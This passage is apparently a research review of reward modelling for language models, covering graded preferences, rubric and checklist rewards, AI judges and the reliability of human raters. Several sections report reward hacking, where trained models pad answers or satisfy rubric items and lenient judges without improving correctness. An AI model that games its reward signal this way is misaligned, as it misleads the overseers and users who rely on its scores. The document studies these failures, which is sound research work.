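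A model trained only to predict the helpfulness rating, coded from 0 to 4, scored 93.0%, and one trained to predict all five rated qualities scored 92.4%. The table shows results for models trained on comparisons, including some that started from the helpfulness-only model.

| Loss | Trained on comparisons only | Started from the helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5% | 92.7% |
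| Margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled | 92.7% | 93.7% |

Using preference strength in the scaled loss raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, or about one more correct choice in every 80 pairs, while using it in the margin loss gained nothing. The scaled model improved most on difficult chat prompts, from 80.3% to 83.5%, but fell from 97.9% to 96.0% on reasoning. Starting from the helpfulness model improved all three versions, which suggests that ratings and comparisons contain partly different information. Wang and colleagues reached 94.1% by extrapolation, which in effect moved the best model further in the direction it had already moved from the helpfulness model.

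Ratings can also help a developer discard all poor responses from a dataset, a use that this benchmark doesn't measure. The helpfulness model's scores mostly stay between 0 and 4, and each level has a meaning, from not helpful to perfectly helpful, so the developer can set a threshold for which responses to keep. The best comparison model gave the benchmark's responses rewards from −33.5 to 2.7. These rewards mean little except when compared with those of other responses to the same prompt, so the developer can't use them to set a threshold for the whole dataset.

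Wang and colleagues also tried training on written explanations, which contain far more detail than a rating on any scale. They trained a model to write a rater's explanation for each pair of responses before naming the better one. The best version of this approach scored 88.1%, while a model of the same type trained to give only the verdict scored 90.0%. More information from raters doesn't help if the training method can't use it well, at least with fewer than 7,000 examples.

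Afsharrad and colleagues compared the ordered-logit model with the older margin, scaled and soft-label losses. They used three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two datasets (HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3) and two benchmarks, for a total of 12 comparisons. The ordered-logit model with matching thresholds had the best average score in seven comparisons, and the all-threshold loss in one. The scaled loss was best in two, and the margin and soft-label losses in one each.

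The ordered-logit model was nonetheless the most dependable choice. In 12 comparisons, it beat the margin loss nine times and tied once, beat the scaled loss nine times, and beat the soft-label loss 11 times. The size of its lead varied. With Llama and HelpSteer2 on RewardBench, it scored 84.3% against 80.2% for the best older loss, but with Llama and HelpSteer3 the gap was only 80.7% to 80.5%. Letting the thresholds differ between A and B gave worse results in ten of the 12 comparisons.

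In one test, the researchers deliberately damaged the training labels by moving a share of them one level up or down at random, so that "slightly better" became either "better" or "equal". Moving three quarters of the labels lowered the RewardBench score from 84.3% to 80.8%, but moving all of them gave 84.6%. More damage should not produce a better model, so differences of three or four points in such scores may be partly due to chance.

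The same test casts doubt on the value of fine grades. Randomly shifting labels by one level removed much of the distinction between neighbouring grades but never turned a preference for A into a preference for B, and the benchmark scores barely fell. When the researchers replaced half the labels with random ones, which often reversed the preference, the score fell to 75.7%. Picking the better response therefore seems to depend much more on which response raters prefer than on exactly how strongly they prefer it. Afsharrad and colleagues describe the one-level shifts as a model of raters who consistently overstate or understate their preferences. But the shifts went up and down equally often, so the test doesn't show what happens when some raters always choose stronger answers than others.

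### Can a reward model predict the strength of a preference?

Benchmarks such as RewardBench test only whether a model prefers the right response. To test whether their model had also learned the strength of preferences, Afsharrad and colleagues had it predict the grade, on a seven-level scale, for 448 new pairs from HelpSteer2. It was exactly right for 29.7% of the pairs and within one level for 72.5%. On the pairs it had trained on, it was exactly right for 60.2%, so much of what it had learned about strength did not carry over to new responses.

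For comparison, the researchers fitted thresholds to the rewards of finished models trained with the older losses. The best of these results were 16.1% exact and 48.7% within one level. Learning the thresholds during training clearly worked better, but these comparison scores are low. In the HelpSteer2 data that Wang and colleagues describe, about 22% of pairs have an average grade of "equal" and another 33% have a slight preference. If the 448 pairs are similar, always answering "equal" would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one level about 55% of the time. Results on HelpSteer3 were better, at about 55% exact and 85% within one level.

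Afsharrad and colleagues also measured how badly reward models err when they choose the wrong response. A Llama model trained on HelpSteer2 with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss made 433 errors on RewardBench, while the ordered-logit model made 282, 35% fewer. The average error margin, the amount by which the worse response's reward exceeded the better one's, fell from 3.83 to 0.50. The researchers present this 87% reduction as a sign that the ordered-logit model errs mainly on close cases.

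Part of the reduction could come from a smaller reward scale. The ordered-logit model's penalty on thresholds also keeps its rewards close together, while the ordinary model has no comparable constraint. Dividing all of the ordinary model's rewards by 7.6 would lower its average error margin by the same 87% without changing which response it prefers in any pair. Comparing each model's error margins with its margins on pairs it judges correctly would separate the effect of scale from any real improvement.

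Smaller differences can still be an advantage. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward difference of 3.83 means that 98% of raters should prefer the response with the higher reward, so an ordinary model that errs by that much is badly overconfident. The practical effect depends on the training algorithm, because some algorithms divide rewards by their standard deviation, which cancels any uniform change of scale. The 35% fall in the number of errors doesn't depend on scale, so it is better evidence that the grades helped.

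### From better rewards to better language models

A better reward model is useful only if it leads to a better language model, and the evidence that grades help with this is weaker. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct directly on the comparisons with DPO, using ordinary, margin and scaled versions of the loss. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts on which an AI judge compares models, the three versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with margins of error of about 3 points. The differences on two other tests were also small, and no version was clearly best.

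Changing the training algorithm had a much larger effect. The language model reached 85.0 on Arena Hard when trained with the best reward model and REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method, but its responses were about 45% longer than those of the DPO models.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested the rating scale. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through the crowdwork site Prolific. Each person read five prompts, each with one response, and rated every response for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This gave 27,375 ratings.

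All the prompts concerned gender. The researchers chose them from collections meant to provoke harmful or biased answers, and had a language model without safety training respond. They sometimes told it to answer as an empathetic person, for instance, or as someone who believes in patriarchy. Each of the 1,761 responses received about three sets of ratings, and raters disagreed roughly 85% of the time.

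Ali and colleagues then used the ratings in four experiments on seven language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They mostly trained with DPO, treating the higher-rated of two responses as preferred. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1 and judged whether each was emotionally aware. Two human experts checked 50 of its judgments and agreed with 85% of them.

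To compare scales, the researchers made a 3-point version of the toxicity ratings by merging the two "agree" levels and the two "disagree" levels. For a binary version, they also dropped the neutral ratings. In a separate experiment, they kept the 5-point scale and changed how they combined different people's ratings of the same response. The table shows the change in toxicity compared with the untrained models.

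| Training data | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings, 5-point scale | −0.242 |
| All ratings, 3-point scale | −0.225 |
| All ratings, binary scale | −0.198 |
| Average rating of each response | −0.229 |
| Majority rating of each response | −0.158 |
| One person's rating of each response | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Using 5-point ratings reduced toxicity 22% more than using binary ratings, which was statistically significant. The researchers call the difference between the 5-point and 3-point scales marginal. How they handled disagreement between raters mattered more than the scale. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than taking the majority rating, and about six times as much as keeping only unanimous ratings.

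The advantage of the finer scale may come from having more comparisons rather than from knowing how strong each preference is. DPO used only the order of the ratings, so "strongly agree" against "disagree" counted the same as "agree" against "disagree". But a finer scale produces fewer ties. Suppose five responses to a prompt each receive a different rating on the 5-point scale. They form ten pairs with a clear winner. On the 3-point scale, two of those pairs become ties, leaving eight. On the binary scale, the neutral response drops out and more pairs become ties, leaving four.

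This would also explain why grades made a difference here but not in the DPO experiment by Wang and colleagues, which kept the pairs the same and changed only how much a strong preference counted. A fine scale may therefore be useful mainly for separating responses that would get the same rating on a coarse scale.

The methods for handling disagreement are also hard to compare because they kept different amounts of data. Unanimous ratings were rare, so a model trained only on them had little data, while keeping every rating gave about three times as many ratings as keeping one per response. Averages and majorities can be compared more fairly because both give each response one rating. Averaging did much better, scoring 0.229 against 0.158 for the majority. If two people strongly disagree that a response is toxic and a third agrees, the majority rating ignores the third person, while the average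 moves from "strongly disagree" to "disagree". Intermediate levels can therefore record a minority's view even when no rater would have chosen them.

Another weakness affects all these results. Each participant saw only five responses drawn at random, so when two responses to the same prompt were paired for training, they must usually have had different raters. A response could win because its rater was lenient, which cannot happen when one person compares two responses side by side.

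### Differences between groups of raters

Participants' backgrounds affected the ratings. Ali and colleagues report that men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, where the 18% is a difference in odds. If women rated responses as toxic 40% of the time, men with 18% lower odds would do so about 35% of the time. Men also had 21% lower odds of seeing stereotypes.

Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of calling a response emotionally aware, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants. Both groups also rated the responses as more sensitive. People aged 51 to 60 had 41% lower odds of finding a response helpful than the youngest group. The researchers found no reliable difference between Germany and the United States on any of the five qualities. Grouping raters by country would therefore have hidden most of the variation the researchers found.

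Ali and colleagues tested whether these differences affected the trained models by training on equal numbers of ratings from each group. Models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than those trained on men's, by 0.035 on the 0-to-1 scale. This is close to the 0.044 gap between 5-point and binary data, so the choice of raters mattered almost as much as the choice of scale. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings.

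Conservative and Black participants were more likely to call a response emotionally aware, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower for emotional awareness. These participants may have accepted a wider range of responses, so that the models learned a less demanding standard. Alternatively, GPT-4o-mini's scores may be closer to how liberal and White raters judge emotional awareness. If so, the lower scores reflect a difference in taste, and a panel of conservative or Black judges might have reversed the ranking. Raters within each group also disagreed a good deal. Their agreement on toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect, so none of the models learned a view that its whole group shared.

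In the fourth experiment, the researchers trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together and compared DPO with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084, while GRPO lowered toxicity by 0.020 and raised emotional awareness by 0.029. For GRPO, they had to turn each rating into a number. They gave "strongly disagree" that a response is toxic a reward of 1, "disagree" 0.8, "neutral" 0.5, "agree" 0.2 and "strongly agree" 0. This makes the step from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" 0.2 and the step from "disagree" to "neutral" 0.3. DPO uses only the order of the ratings, so the researchers didn't have to choose step sizes for it. However, the algorithms differ in many other ways, so the result doesn't show that the choice of numbers caused GRPO's smaller improvements.

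Training for low toxicity alone worked better on toxicity, lowering it by 0.243. It also raised emotional awareness by 0.068, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 0.083 increase from training on emotional awareness. The two qualities apparently overlap in these responses, many of which were openly hostile.

That hostility limits how far the study's results apply to ordinary use. Rating an insult for toxicity is easier than grading two competent explanations of a tax rule, and a finer scale that helps with the first task might only add noise to the second. Both countries are Western, and conservatives and older people were underrepresented.

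Like Kagrecha and colleagues, the researchers created the coarse scales by merging answers people had given on a fine one. People who see only two options may answer differently, because someone who would have chosen "neutral" has to pick a side and may reread the response first. Ali and colleagues recommend that future studies give raters scales of different lengths from the start.

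## Does it help to judge parts or criteria instead of the whole answer?

A finer scale records more precisely how much a rater liked a response, but not which part they liked or why. Developers can instead ask raters whether each sentence contains an error, how well the response does on separate qualities, or whether it meets each criterion on a written list. They can also ask raters to write a critique.

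Suppose someone asks how to treat back pain at home, and a model writes six paragraphs. Five are sound, but the fourth recommends a daily dose of paracetamol high enough to damage the liver. A rater who misses the dose might give the response 4 out of 5, which can reward the dangerous paragraph along with the rest, while a rater who spots it might give a 1, which also counts against the five sound paragraphs.

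If the rater judges each paragraph instead, the fourth gets −1 and the other five get +1, so training can discourage the fourth and keep the rest. The rater still has to notice the dose, but must now rate the paragraph that contains it.

A single overall score can still be useful, so more detailed feedback has to improve on a method that already works. Li and colleagues used their scoring model, trained only on overall 1-to-5 ratings, to train a 3-billion-parameter language model. The language model's average score from GPT-4, also on a 1-to-5 scale, rose from 3.59 to 3.98.

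### Marking errors sentence by sentence

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early test. Raters read a small model's answers to factual questions. They marked irrelevant or repetitive phrases, marked sentences with false or unverifiable claims, and noted whether the answer left anything out. The researchers trained one reward model for each kind of fault. During reinforcement learning, the relevance model scored each clause +1 or −1, the factual model did the same for each sentence, and the completeness model scored the finished answer. The researchers then added these rewards together with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3.

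The same raters also compared whole answers, four to a question. Each task took about six minutes and cost $1.65 per question. In a test on 200 questions, people preferred the model trained on marked errors 61 times (30.5%) and the model trained on comparisons 49 times (24.5%), with ties in the rest. That gap could easily be chance. The model trained on marked errors had a clearer advantage in completeness, at 19.5% against 9.5%.

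Another of their experiments tests whether it helps to know where a fault is. An automatic toxicity detector scored GPT-2's output either once at the end or after every sentence. Training with one score lowered toxicity from 0.192 to 0.130, and training with sentence scores lowered it to 0.081. Both versions used the same detector, so the difference came from the placement of the rewards. The texts were very short, though.

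In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), raters highlighted passages they liked or disliked in longer responses and ticked reasons. The model that had written the response then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each before-and-after pair became a comparison for training. Raters took 455 seconds per pair of responses to highlight passages, give reasons and choose the better response. That was only 9% longer than just choosing the better response, probably because raters spend most of the time reading.

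Human judges rated the resulting model 169 Elo points above one trained on ordinary comparisons, which corresponds to winning about 73% of the time. This evidence is weak because the test used only 40 prompts and the margin of error runs from 4 to 247 points. Training on just the original response and its final rewrite worked nearly as well, so much of the benefit may come from having a corrected version to train on. The method also requires a model that can make the correction. If it can't give the correct safe dose of paracetamol, it may replace one wrong number with another.

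Raters agreed moderately on which response was better, but hardly at all on which exact passages to mark. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that marking different passages doesn't necessarily mean the raters disagreed, since nobody had to mark every fault and a rater might accept another's marks.

Researchers can also get feedback on individual words without asking raters for more. In *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2024) trained a model to turn rejected responses into preferred ones, then penalized the words in new responses that differed from what that model would write. This method made a 2-billion-parameter model's dialogue summaries about 1% longer, compared with about 10% for ordinary RLHF.

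However, rewarding parts separately can encourage padding. In the back-pain example, five +1s and one −1 add up to 4. Adding two harmless paragraphs would raise the total to 6, the same score as a six-paragraph answer with a safe dose and no other errors. When Wu and colleagues removed their relevance reward, answers grew from 102 to 179 words as the model copied from its source material.

### Rating separate attributes

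A rater might give the back-pain response 2 for correctness, 5 for coherence and 4 for completeness. Developers can train a reward model to predict each rating and then combine the predictions. The training signal then reflects the low correctness rating, but does not identify which paragraph is inaccurate.

The evidence that judging parts or criteria separately helps is weak. In the HelpSteer2 experiments, Wang and colleagues got slightly worse results from predicting five qualities than from predicting helpfulness alone. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), an AI judge rated responses from 1 to 5 on instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on the average of the four ratings raised its score on one instruction-following test from 78.1 to 80.0 but lowered its score on another from 77.3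 to 74.6.

One likely reason is that a rater's overall impression affects the separate ratings, as it did for the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study. Another is that overall preferences already contain much of the same information. For *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 487 pairs of responses in which one met a particular standard, such as relevance or freedom from repetition, and the other didn't. A reward model trained on overall comparisons picked the response that met the standard 89.5% of the time, compared with 91.6% for one trained on specific criteria.

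A fixed list of qualities also can't mention paracetamol. A rubric can, because developers usually write a new one for every prompt.

### Checking a response against a rubric

Here is an eight-item rubric for the back-pain question. It uses the weights from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which are 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls to avoid.

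| Criterion | Weight | Six-paragraph response | Shorter, safe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a safe maximum daily dose | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Lists symptoms that need urgent care | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the minimum time between doses | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Warns that cold remedies may contain paracetamol | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Advises staying active | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Mentions heat packs | 0.3 | Yes | No |
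| Says how long recovery usually takes | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Avoids suggesting leftover opioids | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| **Share of total weight** | **5.6** | **0.82** | **0.77** |

The rubric identifies the exact fault, yet the dangerous response gets the higher reward. The training algorithm receives only the final number, which doesn't show whether the missing points were for the dose or for heat packs.

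Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics of 7 to 20 items, usually from a reference answer. They tried adding up the weights, as in the table, and having an AI judge read the whole rubric and give one rating from 1 to 10. The single rating worked better overall. They then compared several ways of preparing the judge, using 3,500 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with physician-written criteria.

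| What the AI judge saw besides the prompt and response | HealthBench score of the trained model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Training with either a rubric or a reference answer alone added about 8 points on HealthBench, and training with a rubric based on a reference answer added 12. Human-written rubrics did no better than the best automatic ones, so the main human work was writing reference answers. HealthBench also scores responses with rubrics, which favours models trained with them.

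*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* uses no human labels. A language model lists the ways that responses of varying quality could fail and gives each item a weight from 0 to 100. An AI judge then scores each item, helped by a computer program when the requirement can be checked exactly. On InFoBench, a test of following detailed instructions, the model trained this way scored 84.1. Training with the same judge but no checklist gave 76.1, and training with two conventional reward models gave 82.0 and 83.5. One of those reward models led to much better results than the checklist on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation. The checklist method also saves human work by using more computing. The judge scores each item 25 times to reduce noise, so comparing two responses on eight items takes 400 judgments.

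### Turning critiques into rewards

A rater could write that the fourth paragraph recommends a dangerous amount of paracetamol. This comment identifies the fault and its location, even if nobody anticipated the problem when choosing the criteria. But a reinforcement learning algorithm requires a numerical reward, so the comment can't be used directly as one.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues began with comments of 50 to 250 words in the HelpSteer3 dataset. A language model turned each comment into short criteria with yes-or-no answers, quoting the words that supported each one. The paracetamol comment might become "accuracy of information: no", which omits the dose and where it appeared. They then trained a reward model to predict the answer for any response and criterion. The reward is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no".

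This model scored 83.6% on RM-Bench and 76.3% on JudgeBench, which both mostly test correctness. A Bradley-Terry model trained on comparisons of the same responses scored 78.5% and 68.9%. Some of the lead came from giving the new model a suitable criterion for each category of test question. With "accuracy of information" as the criterion for every question, it scored 81.9% and 70.9%.

They also trained a language model with a version of the reward model that reasons before it answers. The language model's score on Arena Hard v2 rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 when they used the Bradley-Terry model. The reasoning version takes over a hundred times longer per judgment, so the criteria may not account for the whole gain.

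Other researchers train reward models to write critiques. When Wang and colleagues earlier tried training on raters' explanations, the results were worse than with the verdict alone, perhaps because imitating someone's wording doesn't ensure that the reasons are right. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) instead rewards critiques for their similarity to human ones. It reports that good human critiques are difficult and expensive to collect, and that its similarity measure is right only about 86% of the time, which makes training unstable.

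*EnGRICH* (2026) tests whether a model's reasons match a rater's. GPT-5.5 turns the rater's comment into a checklist of points and matches the model's claims to them. If three of the model's five claims match points on a checklist of four, the score is 2 × 3 / (5 + 4), or 0.67. A reward model that rejects the back-pain response for being too long would reach the right verdict but score low.

### Adding the criteria up again

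The dangerous response scored higher in the table because seven easy points outweighed one serious failure. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows that a model can learn to exploit this kind of scoring. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and had an AI judge score its responses for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed rubrics like those used in training, and appropriateness is the score on separate criteria from physicians, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

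| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, where every item in a group must hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score from a judge who reads the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
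| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that cancels its credit | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The model trained on the weighted sum answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case. Before training, the researchers had edited the original model's answers to see how the reward changed. It fell by less than one point out of 100 when they deleted the most important recommendation, and rose by seven when they named a relevant item without discussing it.

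Grouping would fix the back-pain example. If the four criteria about medicines must all hold, the six-paragraph response loses their combined weight of 3.3 and falls to 0.41, while the shorter response stays at 0.77. In the experiment, though, grouping recovered only part of the loss, because a model can still make up for failing one group by satisfying another. The overall score from a judge who had read the list did about as well as the best grouping. This result and those of Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a rubric may be more useful for preparing an overall judgment than for replacing it. Imitating example responses from the same dataset, with no rubric reward, raised appropriateness to 66.3.

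Developers can also learn the weights from data. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from educational testing to estimate how hard each criterion is and how well it separates better responses from worse ones. This improved the average score by 1.7 points over a standard method. But a criterion can separate responses well without being important, so someone still has to decide how much an error such as a dangerous dose should count.

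### Satisfying the rubric without improving the answer

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward a worse response if the rubric omits something. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared a medical model before and after rubric training. Three leading AI models preferred the trained version on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On 7-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

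The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. It's easy to list what a good answer should contain but impossible to list every way it could mislead.

There are several partial remedies for models gaming the criteria. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* reports that early models sometimes wrote an overview of the response instead of the response itself. The researchers then added a criterion to every checklist requiring the response to address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds criteria during training by comparing the current model's responses with a control model's, so the rubric can catch new ways of gaming it as they appear. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits criteria during training, which makes it harder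 for a model to tailor its responses to a fixed list.

### AI judges in place of raters

Checking eight criteria on every response during training would take too many people, so language models nearly always do it. Their accuracy varies widely. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with the majority verdict of the three leading models. On medical criteria, GPT-OSS-120B matched that verdict 92% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 83% and a smaller Qwen model 62%, mostly because the Qwen model marked unmet criteria as met.

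Training makes such errors more common, since the language model learns to produce what the judge accepts. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that three leading models all rejected rose from 39% at the start of training to 65% later. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Typical mistakes were accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement, or one that addressed the right topic but made the wrong claim. Such a judge might credit the back-pain response for giving a safe maximum dose just because it gives a maximum dose, whether or not that dose is safe.

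The best AI judges agree with medical and scientific experts about as well as experts agree with each other. But strong judges can contradict one another about whole answers. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges compared a model's science answers from before and after training, without a rubric. One preferred the original model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. Some judges also favour long responses or whichever response comes first, and some will defend a choice they didn't make after a researcher secretly swaps it for their own. Scoring each response separately removes the effect of order, but not a bias toward length or a particular tone.

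### Who writes the criteria

Medical rubrics can draw on established standards, but there are none for advice about a manager's mistaken plan. Suppose a rubric has two items, "states the mistake plainly" with a weight of 1.0 and "avoids embarrassing the manager" with a weight of 0.7. Of the two responses from earlier, the plain-spoken response A meets only the first item and gets 0.59, while response B, the private question, meets only the second and gets 0.41. Swapping the weights reverses the result. The rubric writer's idea of good manners then affects every response the judge scores, even if the model's users would weigh the items differently.

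When a criterion is worded vaguely, the judge has to decide what it means. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* adds the same criterion to every checklist. Among other things, it requires a response's professionalism, friendliness, formality or neutrality to suit the context. An AI judge has to decide how formal that is for each user. The training prompts were all in English, and a language model wrote the rest of each checklist.

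Written criteria at least let people read the two weights and object to them, which isn't possible when a rater's sense of courtesy is hidden in a score of 3 out of 5. The reward model from Wang, Zeng and colleagues also accepts a new criterion each time it scores a response, so a developer could use different standards of courtesy for different audiences.

However, their training data favoured criteria that raters shared. More than 7,000 people in over 80 regions wrote the comments, all in English. The researchers kept a criterion only if all three raters of a response had raised something similar, which reduced 1.2 million criteria to about 100,000. This removed careless and eccentric remarks, but it also removed objections that only one rater raised, such as that a response was rude.

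## Would the same rater give the same judgment again?

Developers usually ask a rater each question once and treat the answer as a fact about that person. But the rater who chose plain-spoken advice about the manager's mistake might have chosen the private question on another day, or on a different form. Researchers have tested how stable such judgments are by changing the question's format, repeating the question, and secretly swapping the rater's answer.

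### Ratings against comparisons

Someone who gives one response a 5 and another a 4 should also prefer the first in a direct comparison. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, checked this with 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open model. Thirteen crowdworkers rated each response separately from 1 to 7, and 13 others compared the two responses in each pair, with ties allowed. The researchers turned the ratings into comparisons, counting equal scores as a tie. The table shows the share of pairs with each combination of results.

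| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first better | Comparison: second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Ratings and comparisons gave the same result for 40.6% of pairs. Random answers in the same proportions would have matched about 33% of the time. In only 14.2% of pairs did the ratings favour one response and the comparison favour the other. In the remaining 45%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner.

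Different people used each format, so the 60% also includes ordinary disagreement between raters. Bansal and colleagues measured this disagreement separately by checking one person's comparisons against the majority of three others, with half credit when only one side said "equal". Agreement was 62.7%. Scoring the table above the same way gives 63.1%, so changing the format may have added little disagreement. This check is rough because the two figures may combine people's answers differently.

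In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 graduate students both rated and compared responses, at different times, using 720 pairs from Anthropic's public dataset. A student's ratings and comparisons implied the same answer 60% of the time, about as often as two different students agreed when both made comparisons (59%). If a tie counts as compatible with either choice, the 60% rises to 88%, and in the remaining 12% the student's ratings and comparisons favored opposite responses.

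Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that people make comparisons more reliably than ratings, though developers often choose comparisons for that reason. Agreement between students was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for graded comparisons, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Students mostly disagreed about different pairs in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined in the instructions, which may have lowered agreement in both formats.

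Whether people rate or compare responses can also affect which model seems better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both from GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses from Alpaca. When people compared the chosen responses with those of an older OpenAI model, the comparison-trained reward model improved Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5.0 for the rating-trained one. The comparison-trained model was therefore clearly ahead only when people evaluated by comparison.

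### Asking the same question twice

Some of the students' inconsistency may have come from judging again at a later time. Asking the same question twice would show how much, but few studies do this. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, notes that research on labelling usually compares different people at one time. In Shvets's study, an expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments, then did it again months later. The reader put the divisions in much the same places but gave the segments different labels.

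*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small repeat test with responses from recent chatbots. Participants compared two responses to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. One of the responses drew on personal details they had supplied. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% for pairs they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% for those marked "slightly better".

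If every change was a random slip, a 68% repeat rate would mean that each answer had a one-in-five chance of being wrong, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The margin of error is at least 11 points, and some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other response. Lack of interest is an unlikely explanation for the changes, because these people were judging answers to their own questions and the researchers had picked pairs that differed substantially.

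Judgments that depend less on taste can be steadier. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two texts were, then saw some pairs again in reverse order. Each rater's scores were highly stable, even after a long delay.

In the largest study of this kind, *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two existing datasets for cases in which one person had happened to score two similar prompts or the responses to them. The datasets were PRISM, which used the 100-point slider, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to answer a prompt. The researchers called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

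Neither figure is a true repeat rate. The two responses were identical in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, and in only 44 did they also come from the same model. In the other 71 pairs, the rater may have had good reason to score the responses differently. The PluriHarms figure is based on only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers expected four of those pairs to get different scores. For example, they thought a request for students' personal details should seem more harmful than a question about how a school records grades. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29.2% of the scores differed by more than 15 points.

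Two of the equivalent pairs show why it matters whether raters' errors are independent. One pair asked, in different words, how to reverse-engineer an app to find its weaknesses. Although 22.2% of raters gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart, the average scores were almost the same, at 48.2 and 49.3. The other pair asked for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and its average scores were 79.6 and 64.7. Adding raters wouldn't remove that gap, because the wording shifted the scores of the group as a whole. But one version mentioned ignoring alarms and rapidly increasing reactivity, so some raters may reasonably have found it more dangerous. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

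Pooled judgments can be very consistent even when individual ones are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot responses, repeatedly split its human judgments into random halves and estimated people's overall preferences from each. The two estimates matched closely, with a reliability of 0.966 to 0.975, where 1 is perfect. But if wording affects all raters in the same way, the effect would appear in both halves, so this test can't detect it.

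### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues explain inconsistent ratings with ideas from survey research and psychology. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave nearly unrelated answers. He concluded that they had no stable opinion. Researchers call an answer given without a real opinion a non-attitude. People may give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

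A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described people who chose A over B but gave B the higher number, a reversal much like those between ratings and comparisons. The same rater might prefer the plain-spoken advice about the manager when thinking about honesty and the private question when thinking about embarrassment.

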